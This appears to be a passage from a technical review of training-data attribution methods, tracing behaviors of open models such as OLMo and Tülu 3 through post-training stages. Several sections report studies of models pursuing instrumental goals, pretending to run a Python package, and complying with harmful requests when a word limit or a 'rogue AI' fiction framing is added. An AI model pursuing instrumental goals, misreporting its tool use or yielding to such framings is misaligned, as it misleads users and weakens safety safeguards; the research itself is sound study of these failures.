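In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid counting how often facts appear in the training data. They took eight models, each trained on web pages collected in a different year, and measured how much the loss on a question and its correct answer varied across the models, relative to the average loss. High variation suggests that some years' text covered the subject better than others. They then tracked 16,239 benchmark questions through the training of Pythia, OLMo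 and two other model families. High- and low-variation questions were about equally easy at the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, but by the end the high-variation questions led by an average of 7.3 percentage points after adjusting for chance. The lead shrank to 1.4 points after controlling for several measures of difficulty. Because variation doesn't measure frequency, it can't replace counts in testing whether models learn rare facts later.

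*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) varied the form of the text more directly, training OLMo 2 7B on the same knowledge retold as blog posts, Stack Exchange posts and textbooks. The three forms worked about equally well, and a mixture was best for factual questions. Textbooks were best for multiple-choice questions that required inference. Adding background knowledge helped about as much as adding the same amount of paraphrased text. Some of the apparent effect of frequency in natural text may therefore come from the variety and context that accompany frequent facts.

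Experiments with invented facts control exposure exactly, so they give the best evidence of what one exposure does. But Chang and colleagues' passages are odd. They told GPT-4 to begin and end every sentence with a named entity, and the correct answers to some probes are phrases such as "Mars' inhabitants", which test wording more than knowledge. No other document in the corpus mentions Zorgon, whereas even an obscure real town has a country, a climate and neighbors that the model may have already learned about. Models might forget real facts more slowly because related text keeps reinforcing them, or faster because similar facts interfere. To measure this, researchers would need to insert facts about real but little-known places throughout a training run, and vary the number of exposures separately from the number of wordings.

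## Tracing an assistant's behavior through open post-training

Post-training uses much less data than pretraining, so researchers can often repeat a whole stage with some examples removed. Banaei and colleagues, for instance, used AI2's released code to rerun every post-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, with and without the documents they had inserted in midtraining. Repeating a stage without certain examples directly tests whether they mattered, but researchers first have to find the examples to remove, and the three stages define an example differently.

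### What counts as a training example

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a training example is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it normally covers only the answer's tokens, so influence scores designed for pretraining text need little change.

Preference tuning uses pairs of replies. The usual method for open models is direct preference optimization (DPO), where each example is a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. The loss is

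$$\ell = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is a reply's probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy from the start of the stage, $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls if the preferred reply gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to their starting values. It starts at 0.69 and, with $\beta = 0.1$, falls to 0.31 once the preferred reply is 148 times as likely as it was at the start and the rejected one is 1/148 as likely.

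The model learns only from the difference between the two replies, so a pair in which both refuse a request teaches it little about refusing. At the start of training, swapping a pair's labels exactly reverses its gradient, so swapping changes the total gradient by twice as much as removing the pair does.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on answers it writes itself. It answers each prompt several times, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing the final number with the correct one, and the update makes the better answers more likely. Each training example therefore consists of a prompt, one of the model's answers and the reward for that answer. OLMo 3 7B trained on about 105,000 prompts at this stage, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The prompts alone are an incomplete record because the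 answers also depended on the model's weights at the time and on random sampling, so a researcher with a checkpoint can generate new answers but cannot recover the original ones.

Leaving out an example is also ambiguous in reinforcement learning. Removing one answer from a step makes the weights slightly different from those in the original run, so the model may write different answers from then on. A replay can either keep the original later answers or let the model write new ones, and the two choices measure different effects.

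### Finding the stage

Tülu 3, AI2's post-trained version of Meta's Llama 3.1, comes with a model and data for each stage, as OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 do. A researcher can ask each model the same questions, find the stage where the answers change, and search that stage's data.

The stages don't always form a single sequence. OLMo 3 has a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning, and an Instruct branch, which answers directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the Instruct models train on the Think branch's SFT data before training on their own. A difference between the base model and the Instruct SFT model could therefore come from either dataset.

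The table shows four behaviors with different histories. The first row uses the scale of Kou and colleagues, on which 1 is a full match with the user. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) counted how often the model failed to recall information from its prompt. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used 76 tasks to measure how often OLMo 3 pursued instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving almost any other goal. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether OLMo 3 distinguishes fabricated statistics from sound ones, and a score of 0 means it does not distinguish them at all.

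| Behavior | Base | SFT | DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching British spelling (OLMo 2 7B) | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| Recall failures per 400 (OLMo 2 7B) | 194 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| Pursuing instrumental goals (OLMo 3) | not given | 25.0% | 38.2% | 11.8% |
| Spotting fabricated statistics (OLMo 3) | not given | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Comparing only the start and end of a stage can miss changes within it. During RLVR, the rate of instrumental goals rose to 46.1% at step 200 before ending below its starting level. The weakness in the last row was already present after SFT, so there is no point in searching the preference data for its origin.

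### From British spelling to the preference data

Kou and colleagues traced the spelling result across the training stages. Of the 0.113 fall between the base model and the DPO model, 45% happened during SFT and 55% during DPO. RLVR changed almost nothing.

The DPO step is easier to interpret because both models use the same chat format. Base models were not trained on that format, and using it can affect their scores. With the chat format, base OLMo 2 7B scored 0.413 for matching an informal style, while elsewhere the paper gives 0.023, apparently without the format.

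The researchers found few obvious causes in the preference data, where only 0.81% of prompts triggered their dialect detectors. Adding 60,000 dialect pairs to OLMo 2 1B's preference tuning made its replies match the user's dialect more. But adding 1,000 pairs (about the natural share), 5,000 or 20,000 had no measurable effect on dialect features absent from those pairs.

So the small number of dialect prompts probably doesn't explain why replies became more standard. A likelier cause is that most pairs have replies in standard American English, though no one has retrained the model without those pairs. The experiment that added pairs used other dialects and a smaller model, so it is only indirect evidence about British spelling.

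The amount of training data on a topic can also be a poor guide to how well a model handles it. *Watch the Weights* (2025) classified samples of an OLMo model's post-training data and found that 4.8% of SFT examples and 7.7% of preference examples involved mathematics. The model solved only 8.5% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

### LESS: gradients from a short preliminary run

LESS, the selection method of Xia and colleagues, starts from a few target examples of the desired skill. It works as follows:

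1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the data for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. Only a small set of added weights changes, which keeps the gradients short.
2. At each checkpoint, calculate the update that Adam would make for each candidate example. Compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors.
3. Calculate and compress the gradients of the target examples in the same way.
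4. Compare each candidate with the target and select the highest-scoring 5%.

The score is

$$\text{score}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \, \cos\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_i, z'),\, \Gamma(\theta_i, z)\big)$$

where $\Gamma$ is the Adam update for candidate $z$, $z'$ is the target, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in epoch $i$. For 270,000 candidates, the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU and 17.7 gigabytes of storage. Scoring them for a new target then took less than a minute.

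On TyDiQA, a question-answering test in nine languages, Llama 2 7B scored 56.2 after training on the 5% of the data that LESS selected, 52.7 after training on a random 5%, and 54.0 after training on all of it. For one Bengali question, LESS ranked an English question-answering example highest, while word matching found Bengali examples of unrelated tasks.

These results show that the selected examples are enough to teach a skill, but attribution is about whether the model would have behaved differently without them. Many other examples might have taught the skill just as well. Xia and colleagues write that this kind of score "does not permit counterfactual reasoning".

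LESS takes its gradients from the preliminary run, so they don't describe the run that produced the finished model. Even with Pythia 14M, LESS selected useful data for much larger Pythia models, which suggests that its scores mostly capture general properties of the examples. This helps with choosing data but makes LESS a weak guide to a particular model's history. For attribution, its top-ranked examples are best treated as candidates to test by retraining.

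### Rejecting true facts in Tülu 3

Tülu 3 sometimes denies true statements. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may answer that Franklin did not invent it. Murray, Qi and colleagues traced this error to the SFT data in *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), using a gradient-free method called TURF. A language model describes every training prompt and answer in short phrases. TURF finds the 1,000 answer descriptions most similar to the faulty behavior, then counts the features their prompts share.

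The search led to about 250 examples in a dataset of 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge users. In a typical example, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the assistant correctly answers that he did not. The examples are all accurate, so a filter for bad data would keep them. The model had learned to associate the form of the question with a denial.

To test this explanation, Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of these examples. Using fewer reduced false denials, and so did adding correctly answered questions about real inventions. The models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Removing the rest of the dataset also reduced false denials, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

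Another habit from SFT, pretending to use a Python package that Tülu 3 can't run, lasted through DPO and RLVR. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. About 65% of that dataset's answers use the package. Adding LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions made the finished model pretend to use the package 50% more often. Murray and colleagues did not retrain the later stages, so it is still unclear how much those stages alter such habits.

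### Harmful requests with a word limit in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, traces a safety failure to preference pairs. OLMo 2 7B always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, both after SFT and after DPO. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the request, the SFT model still always refused, but the DPO model complied 95% of the time. Harmful replies to 120 similar prompts from real users also rose sharply from SFT to DPO.

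The method compares activations, the internal values a model computes while processing text. For each of 150 prompts that showed the failure, Xiao and Aranguri ran the SFT model's refusal and the DPO model's harmful reply through the SFT model, then subtracted the refusal's average activations from the harmful reply's. They averaged these differences to get the probe. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they likewise subtracted the rejected reply's average activations from the preferred reply's, then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of these differences to the probe.

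Most of the highest-ranked pairs had a crude or insulting request with detailed instructions, a preferred reply that complied, and a rejected reply that refused. The researchers then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
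| Remove all pairs with a reply from any of four models | 84% |

The 63% figure is the best measure of what the pairs contributed as a group. Training on swapped labels makes the model more likely to refuse, so the 78% figure also includes the effect of that new training. Neither figure measures the effect of any single pair.

The third result is less precise than it looks, because removing four of the twenty language models that wrote the replies would discard about 37% of the pairs, or 140,000, if each wrote equally many. The 84% is also the best result from four methods of choosing which models to remove, each of which gave a different set of four.

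The labels probably explain part of the problem. GPT-4o graded the replies to each prompt, and the highest-graded reply became the preferred one. A refusal doesn't follow any instructions about length or tone, so it may have received a low grade even when refusing was right.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with a version of LESS adapted to preference pairs and with a simple filter that used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the preferred reply was than the rejected one. Both reduced harmful replies less than the probe did when they removed 30,000 pairs, but more when they removed the smallest number tested. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini.

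The $30 does not include the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers tested 8,000 candidates on both models, with and without formatting instructions. At 100 replies per combination, they would have had to generate and score 3.2 million replies. For a single behavior, then, the simple filter could be cheaper overall.

Removing the pairs did not noticeably affect mathematics or instruction following, but swapping them slightly reduced mathematics scores. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

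### Predicting the effects of OLMo 3's preference data

A similar problem affects Dolci, the preference dataset for OLMo 3. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what DPO on Dolci would teach a model before running it. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Features more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones should become more common after training.

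For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much groups of features changed. Predictions for particular kinds of prompts explained 58%. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so accuracy on new kinds of prompts may be lower.

DPO made all four models tested (7 to 70 billion parameters) less likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, so some of the lost safety came from a general decline in refusals. In many of the preference pairs responsible, the prompt presented a harmful request as fiction. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes one in which the user asks the model to play a rogue AI in a world without ethics and find a drug dealer, and the preferred reply plays along.

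The most reliable fix was to change the training reward:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

where $s$ measures how strongly a reply shows the unwanted behavior and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. This improved refusals of harmful requests more consistently than removing pairs did, partly because a large penalty can push the model further toward refusing than the original data pushed it away. For the same reason, its success doesn't measure how much the original pairs contributed.

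Filtering failed to remove a stranger behavior, writing fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. Dolci contains requests for such stories, and DPO made the model more willing to write them even after the researchers removed matching pairs. The researchers found a much larger group of similar examples in OLMo 3's SFT data. DPO may have strengthened something the model learned during SFT, so that even unrelated fan fiction in the preference data could bring it out.

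AI2 (2026) presents this work as a benefit of releasing individual preference pairs and intermediate checkpoints. The fan fiction case shows why data from earlier stages is also needed.

### Where a behavior appears and where the model learned it

The stage at which a behavior first appears may only have brought out something the model had already learned. The title of *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes the result of trying to remove SFT behaviors from OLMo 3 7B by filtering its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the midtrained model on 25,000 examples, then scored the examples to find those behind habits such as using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained.

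For most behaviors, removing the examples chosen by any attribution method worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Many of the behaviors also appeared after training on programming problems alone.

The same methods worked better when the researchers knew where the bad data was. They mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which makes a model trained on it behave badly on other subjects too. They then removed half of the mixture.

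| How the researchers chose the examples to remove | Misaligned replies after retraining |
|---|---|
| No removal | 18.7% |
| At random | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 12.2% |
| Change in activations during training | 6.1% |
| Probe | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 0.0% |

The judge did best here, but the probe did best in the largest OLMo 2 removals. A judge can easily recognize bad financial advice, while a preference pair can encourage harmful compliance without being very toxic.

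The researchers' main explanation for the failures is that SFT shifts the model into an assistant role that it partly learned in midtraining. Refusal was the exception, because targeted filtering reduced it, and adding the highest-scoring refusal examples to the programming data brought it back. However, the experiment used only 1% of the SFT data and trained a small set of added weights, so filtering might work differently in the full run.

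Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning by swapping instruction data between two models. They fine-tuned both OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B on each model's instruction data, using three random seeds per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases. The results grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data, which suggests that the fine-tuning data did not determine the biases.

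The exchange experiment indicates that pretraining did more than fine-tuning to shape the overall pattern of biases, although comparing stages alone would have suggested the opposite. In one test of whether a believable conclusion sways judgments of an argument, the base models scored close to zero, at 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After their usual fine-tuning, they scored −0.32 and 0.50, so this bias appeared during fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so their pretraining text may not explain the result of the exchange experiment. Similar results with Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in design, make the conclusion more convincing.

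Kou and colleagues found a comparable pattern in dialects. The base OLMo 2 7B model already matched higher-status varieties of English more than lower-status ones. Post-training reduced the matching but did not create that ranking.

The benefit of a training choice may also appear only after a later stage. Ettinger and colleagues report that favoring shorter replies during DPO lowered OLMo 3's benchmark scores at that stage but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Someone who compared only the models before and after reinforcement learning would wrongly credit the whole improvement to the reinforcement learning data.

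Repeating fine-tuning from different checkpoints can help show which stage of training a behavior came from. In the OLMo 3 filtering study, the researchers repeated their fine-tuning from a checkpoint from before midtraining. Training on a narrow subject reproduced the assistant habits less well than training on the full mixture, and the gap was larger than when they started from the midtrained model. This supports the idea that midtraining had already taught some of those habits, although the earlier model also needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as a coherent assistant.

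## Whether the final weights can stand in for the training run

For most models that anyone can download, an investigator has only the final weights and, with luck, some of the training data. Open releases such as OLMo and Tülu 3 are exceptions.

There is a reasonable case for using only the final weights. They are the weights people use, and an effect that later training erased can't change the model's current answers. Using one set of weights also takes much less computation. Isonuma and Titov note that researchers often use only the last checkpoint even when they have others, because each additional one requires another round of gradient calculations.

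### EK-FAC

The main obstacle to using the influence function on a large model is the size of its curvature matrix. For a single layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the matrix has about 5.6 trillion entries.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces it with something much smaller. Grosse and colleagues applied it to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). It treats each layer separately and assumes that the layer's inputs $a$ are uncorrelated with the backward signals $b$, the two lists that the ghost dot-product also uses. If $A$ is the average of $a a^{\top}$ over the training data and $S$ is the average of $b b^{\top}$, then multiplying a gradient $G$ by the inverse curvature becomes

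$$H^{-1} G \approx S^{-1} G A^{-1}$$

For the same layer, $A$ and $S$ together have about 10 million entries. The eigenvalue correction then remeasures the curvature along the directions these two matrices define. A small constant, called damping, keeps nearly flat directions from dominating the result.

EK-FAC works with full gradients, which are too large to store for a whole corpus, so each new question requires computing every training gradient again. Earlier studies of this kind on models with billions of parameters covered fewer than 100 model outputs and searched only a small part of the corpus.

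### TrackStar

TrackStar avoids the repetition by compressing each training gradient once and keeping it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, used it to search all 160 billion tokens of a web corpus for text that influenced an 8-billion-parameter model. (This is a different group from Chang and Park's, which inserted invented facts into OLMo's training data.) The score is

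$$I(z, z') = \frac{G(z)}{\lVert G(z) \rVert} \cdot \frac{G(z')}{\lVert G(z') \rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2}\, P\, \frac{\nabla \ell(\theta^*, z)}{\sqrt{v}}$$

$v$ is the running average of squared gradients from the optimizer, Adafactor. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ shrinks the entries that are large for nearly every text. $P$ is a random projection that compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ approximates the curvature and reduces the weight of whatever the test questions have in common, such as their sentence template. The last step scales each vector to length one. The compressed gradients of 365 million texts take up 87 terabytes. Once they are stored, answering a new question requires only dot products.

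$v$ is part of the optimizer state, which most releases leave out. Its absence probably matters little. In a test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, adding $v$ hardly improved the results when an ordinary version of $R$ was already used. Scaling gradients to length one made a much bigger difference. Anyone with the corpus could also estimate average squared gradients with an extra pass over it.

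In the main test, Chang and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked texts for each of 5,415 facts stated that fact. They also trained the final model for one more step on each of the top ten texts. The first column of the table averages the reciprocal of the rank of the first supporting text, so a first supporting text in second place counts as 0.5. Gecko is a model that compares texts by meaning.

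| Search method | Reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting text in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

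Word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but the text TrackStar found had more effect on the model. In the Wikipedia test, the text TrackStar found raised the answer's probability by 0.90 points, while sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52.

Much of the influential text seems to support a good guess. For a question about one man's native language, the top text gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch likely. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top text was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa, and may have done so by associating the first name with Ethiopia. Some results were noise, such as the top text for the city where Cadillac was founded, which advertised a podcast about games and comics.

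The one-step test suits TrackStar because a single step at the final weights changes the answer roughly in proportion to the product of two gradients computed at those weights, and TrackStar's score is a version of that product. Such a score doesn't guarantee a good result, since plain dot products did poorly. The test also measures only which texts would affect the model now, not whether the model would have answered differently if those texts had been missing from pretraining.

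Fewer of the top-ranked texts stated a fact when it occurred at least 10,000 times in the corpus than when it was moderately common. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to badly formed questions. They also suggest that the model learned the very common facts early, so the texts it learned them from have small gradients at the final checkpoint.

### What an influence function measures

The influence function ignores the data order and assumes that training has converged. Bae, Ng and colleagues found that it matches retraining less well than it matches the proximal Bregman response function, which describes a small adjustment to the finished model. The adjustment slightly changes how much one example counts, then finds nearby weights that reflect this change while keeping the model's outputs on the training data close to what they are now. Before the change, the current weights already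 solve this problem exactly, even if training never converged. An influence function can therefore be accurate about this adjustment and still be a poor guide to retraining.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues object that this standard is tailored to influence functions. Their own standard compares ordinary further training with and without the example:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\theta^* + \Delta\theta(D_{-i}),\, z'\big) - \ell\big(\theta^* + \Delta\theta(D),\, z'\big)\Big]$$

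$\Delta\theta(D)$ is the change in weights from further training on all the data, $\Delta\theta(D_{-i})$ is the change without example $i$, and the average is over random data orders. This measures how sensitive the model currently is to the example.

The answer also depends on how long the further training lasts. Suppose a model has two weights, and the test loss is equally sensitive to both. Leaving out example A removes a push of 1 on a weight where the curvature is 1. Leaving out B removes a push of 0.5 on a weight where the curvature is 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, the resulting changes are:

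| Further training | Effect of leaving out A | Effect of leaving out B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 100 steps | 1.00 | 4.76 |
| Until the weights settle | 1.00 | 50.00 |

A dot product of gradients makes A twice as important as B, which is correct for the first step. The influence function makes B 50 times as important as A, which is correct only after thousands of steps, and neither ratio is close to correct at 100 steps.

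Wei and colleagues actually ran the experiment on four tabular datasets, the CIFAR-10 photographs and a set of movie-review sentences. For the photographs and the reviews, they left out each of 50 examples in turn and repeated the further training in 100 random orders each time, for 5,000 runs per dataset. Dot products started out among the most accurate methods but got worse as further training continued. Older influence-function methods stayed about as accurate or improved, but never matched the dot products' best accuracy.

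EK-FAC matched or beat LiSSA, an older approximation, on three of the six datasets and did worse on the other three. DataInf, a shortcut for the curvature calculation, gave almost the same scores as plain dot products, so its extra mathematics made little difference.

All the methods did much worse on photographs and text than on tables. Wei and colleagues concede that in those cases the scores may not resemble the effects of further training at all. Asking how sensitive the final model is to a training example, rather than how much the example contributed during training, makes the question answerable in principle, but these methods did not answer it well for the models closest to those of interest here. It is also unclear how much further training is the right amount.

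The scores also depend on a method's settings and on how much text it searches. Wei and colleagues got a better match from two of the methods with a damping constant of 0.01 than with the 0.001 used in an earlier study. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, its reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 distracting sentences per fact to 0.001 with the full 19.6 million. They attribute most of the drop to the kind of gradient TRAK uses and to its lack of length normalization. Success on a few hundred candidates is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a pretraining corpus.

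### Checking scores against retraining

A fairer comparison is to retrain a model on many random subsets of its data and check whether each method's scores predicted the results. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) built collections of retrained models for this purpose. They tested EK-FAC at the final checkpoint alongside TRAK and two methods that use several checkpoints, TracInCP and SOURCE.

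For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, EK-FAC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.464 with the losses, averaged over five retraining runs per subset. How good that is depends on the noise. Suppose the variance between runs on the same subset is $\lambda$ times the variance between subsets. Even a perfect prediction of the average result then has a correlation of only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

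with the mean of $R$ runs. Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ at 0.39 for GPT-2, which puts the ceiling at about 0.96 with five runs, so EK-FAC got roughly halfway. For CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ is 3.43. The ceiling there is 0.77 with five runs and only 0.48 with one.

The GPT-2 result also came from averaging EK-FAC scores over ten separately fine-tuned models. Someone with one downloaded model can't do that, so 0.464 is probably higher than what they could get from the final weights of a single run.

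MAGIC scores much higher partly because it is a better method and partly because it was tested differently, with the starting weights and data order held fixed. This removes most of the chance variation and suits a method built to predict one particular run.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues directly compared MAGIC with a dot product of gradients on language models, using the same removed blocks of text for both methods. MAGIC easily did better over short stretches of training. But the researchers lacked the resources to run TrackStar or SOURCE, so a better single-checkpoint method might have narrowed the gap.

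Methods that follow the whole run don't have to assume convergence, but they add other errors. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, even the formula designed for AdamW reached a correlation of only 0.09 on a convolutional digit classifier at a learning rate of 0.001. So a complete record helps most when the stretch of training is short or the learning rate is low. Otherwise, a trajectory method may be no more reliable than one that uses only the final weights.

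### Results on practical tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with each other and with simpler alternatives on tasks developers might use them for. No method was best on every task.

One task was choosing pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's design. The researchers trained the model from step 30,000 for 200 more steps on selected web text. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 50.63% with text chosen by a classifier for educational quality, 50.26% with either gradient similarity or word matching, and 49.83% with random text. Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection, and the classifier took 1.07 times as much.

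Another task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In the harder version, the harmless data included safe replies, such as refusals, to harmful requests. The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe replies to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.686 | 0.510 |
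| Similarity of internal activations | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

The gradient methods often confused harmful replies with refusals of similar requests. A text classifier is the obvious choice for this task, and it needs no access to the model.

Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts, for example Microsoft with Google, so that shared names no longer identified the right text. On Llama 3.2 1B, EK-FAC then had a reciprocal rank of 0.881, compared with 0.683 for word matching. On Pythia 1B the two were almost equal, at 0.766 and 0.771, and gradient similarity beat both. Word matching's large lead in the TrackStar study may therefore depend heavily on questions that share names with the texts that answer them.

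DATE-LM doesn't show whether using more checkpoints is worthwhile, because it ran all its gradient methods at a single checkpoint. The LESS paper used several, but Jiao and colleagues used one in DATE-LM for simplicity and an equal comparison, noting that three would triple the computation. With one checkpoint, LESS did not beat random selection of fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B on any of three benchmarks. The original LESS experiments also used different data and an older model, so the use of fewer checkpoints is only one possible reason for this result.

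### Whether the methods agree

The choice of attribution method would matter less if different methods ranked the same documents highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether they do, using 12 methods on 35 models fine-tuned from seven base models, including OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B. The methods used gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or word overlap.

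Methods of the same kind agreed moderately, but methods of different kinds hardly agreed. For example, the rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. The pattern was similar across models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one experiment. Hand inspection suggested that the methods disagreed because word matching often grouped examples that shared an instruction template, while gradients and embeddings grouped examples with similar kinds of answers, such as refusals.

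Schoenegger and Roth found negligible correlation between the full rankings produced by gradient similarity and influence functions, but they could often use one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. They interpret this as agreement about relative importance. However, if two rankings without ties put 75% of pairs in the same order, their Kendall rank correlation is 0.5, so the two findings seem to conflict.

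The likely explanation is that the researchers fitted a separate prediction for each test example, which could reverse the order. Two methods could then agree on some test examples, rank documents in nearly opposite orders on others, and still do well. Using one in place of the other would therefore be much riskier than the paper suggests. The influence function in this study also used DataInf's shortcut, so the result may not apply to EK-FAC.

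The methods based on gradients or internal activations used a single set of weights for each model. The study therefore shows that different methods can give different answers when they use only the final weights, but it does not show whether adding checkpoints would bring those answers closer together.

### When extra checkpoints are worth the cost

Using extra checkpoints to choose training data has rarely been worthwhile. For example, GRASP predicted the value of pretraining subsets better with one checkpoint than TRAK did with five.

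The case for using intermediate checkpoints is stronger when the goal is to predict what happens when examples are removed, because SOURCE had its largest advantage on models that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training. Language models usually fit both descriptions. Using a few checkpoints is also practical at fine-tuning scale. For TrackStar's corpus, ten checkpoints would require ten passes over 160 billion tokens and produce about 870 terabytes of compressed gradients, and nobody has shown that the results would improve enough to justify this.

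No amount of computation on the final weights, however, can establish when the model acquired a behavior. The weights retain a faint trace of the data order, which Kuditipudi and colleagues detected across many sequences, but the trace is too weak to date a single document or skill. A researcher with checkpoints can test for the behavior at each one.

Finding the responsible text takes more care. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns against comparing influence-function scores from different checkpoints, because each score describes the effect of a small change around one checkpoint's weights and depends on the curvature there. A document whose score doubles between two checkpoints has not necessarily become twice as important. TracIn-style scores are easier to compare because they all estimate changes in the same test loss. But Nishida and colleagues showed, using their own measure,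 that calculations from widely spaced checkpoints are least accurate early in training, when many behaviors first appear.

Paying contributors is harder still, because it requires an amount for each contributor rather than a list of likely sources. TrackStar's scores are cosine similarities and don't add up to a total. Raw influence scores can be tiny for a document that the model has learned well, so payments based on them would penalize the owners of the most thoroughly used text.

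| Question | Are the final weights enough? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| What would change if a document were removed? | For large groups of documents, they give a rough estimate. For one document in pretraining, no. | Retraining without the group, or replaying a short stretch of the run |
| Why did the model make this prediction? | Often enough to find candidate texts, but not to prove that they caused it | Word search for texts that state the answer, and retraining to test the candidates |
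| When did the model acquire this behavior? | No | Checkpoints to find the date, and the data order to find the text |
| How much should each contributor receive? | No | Scores recorded during training, plus an agreed test set and a rule for duplicates |
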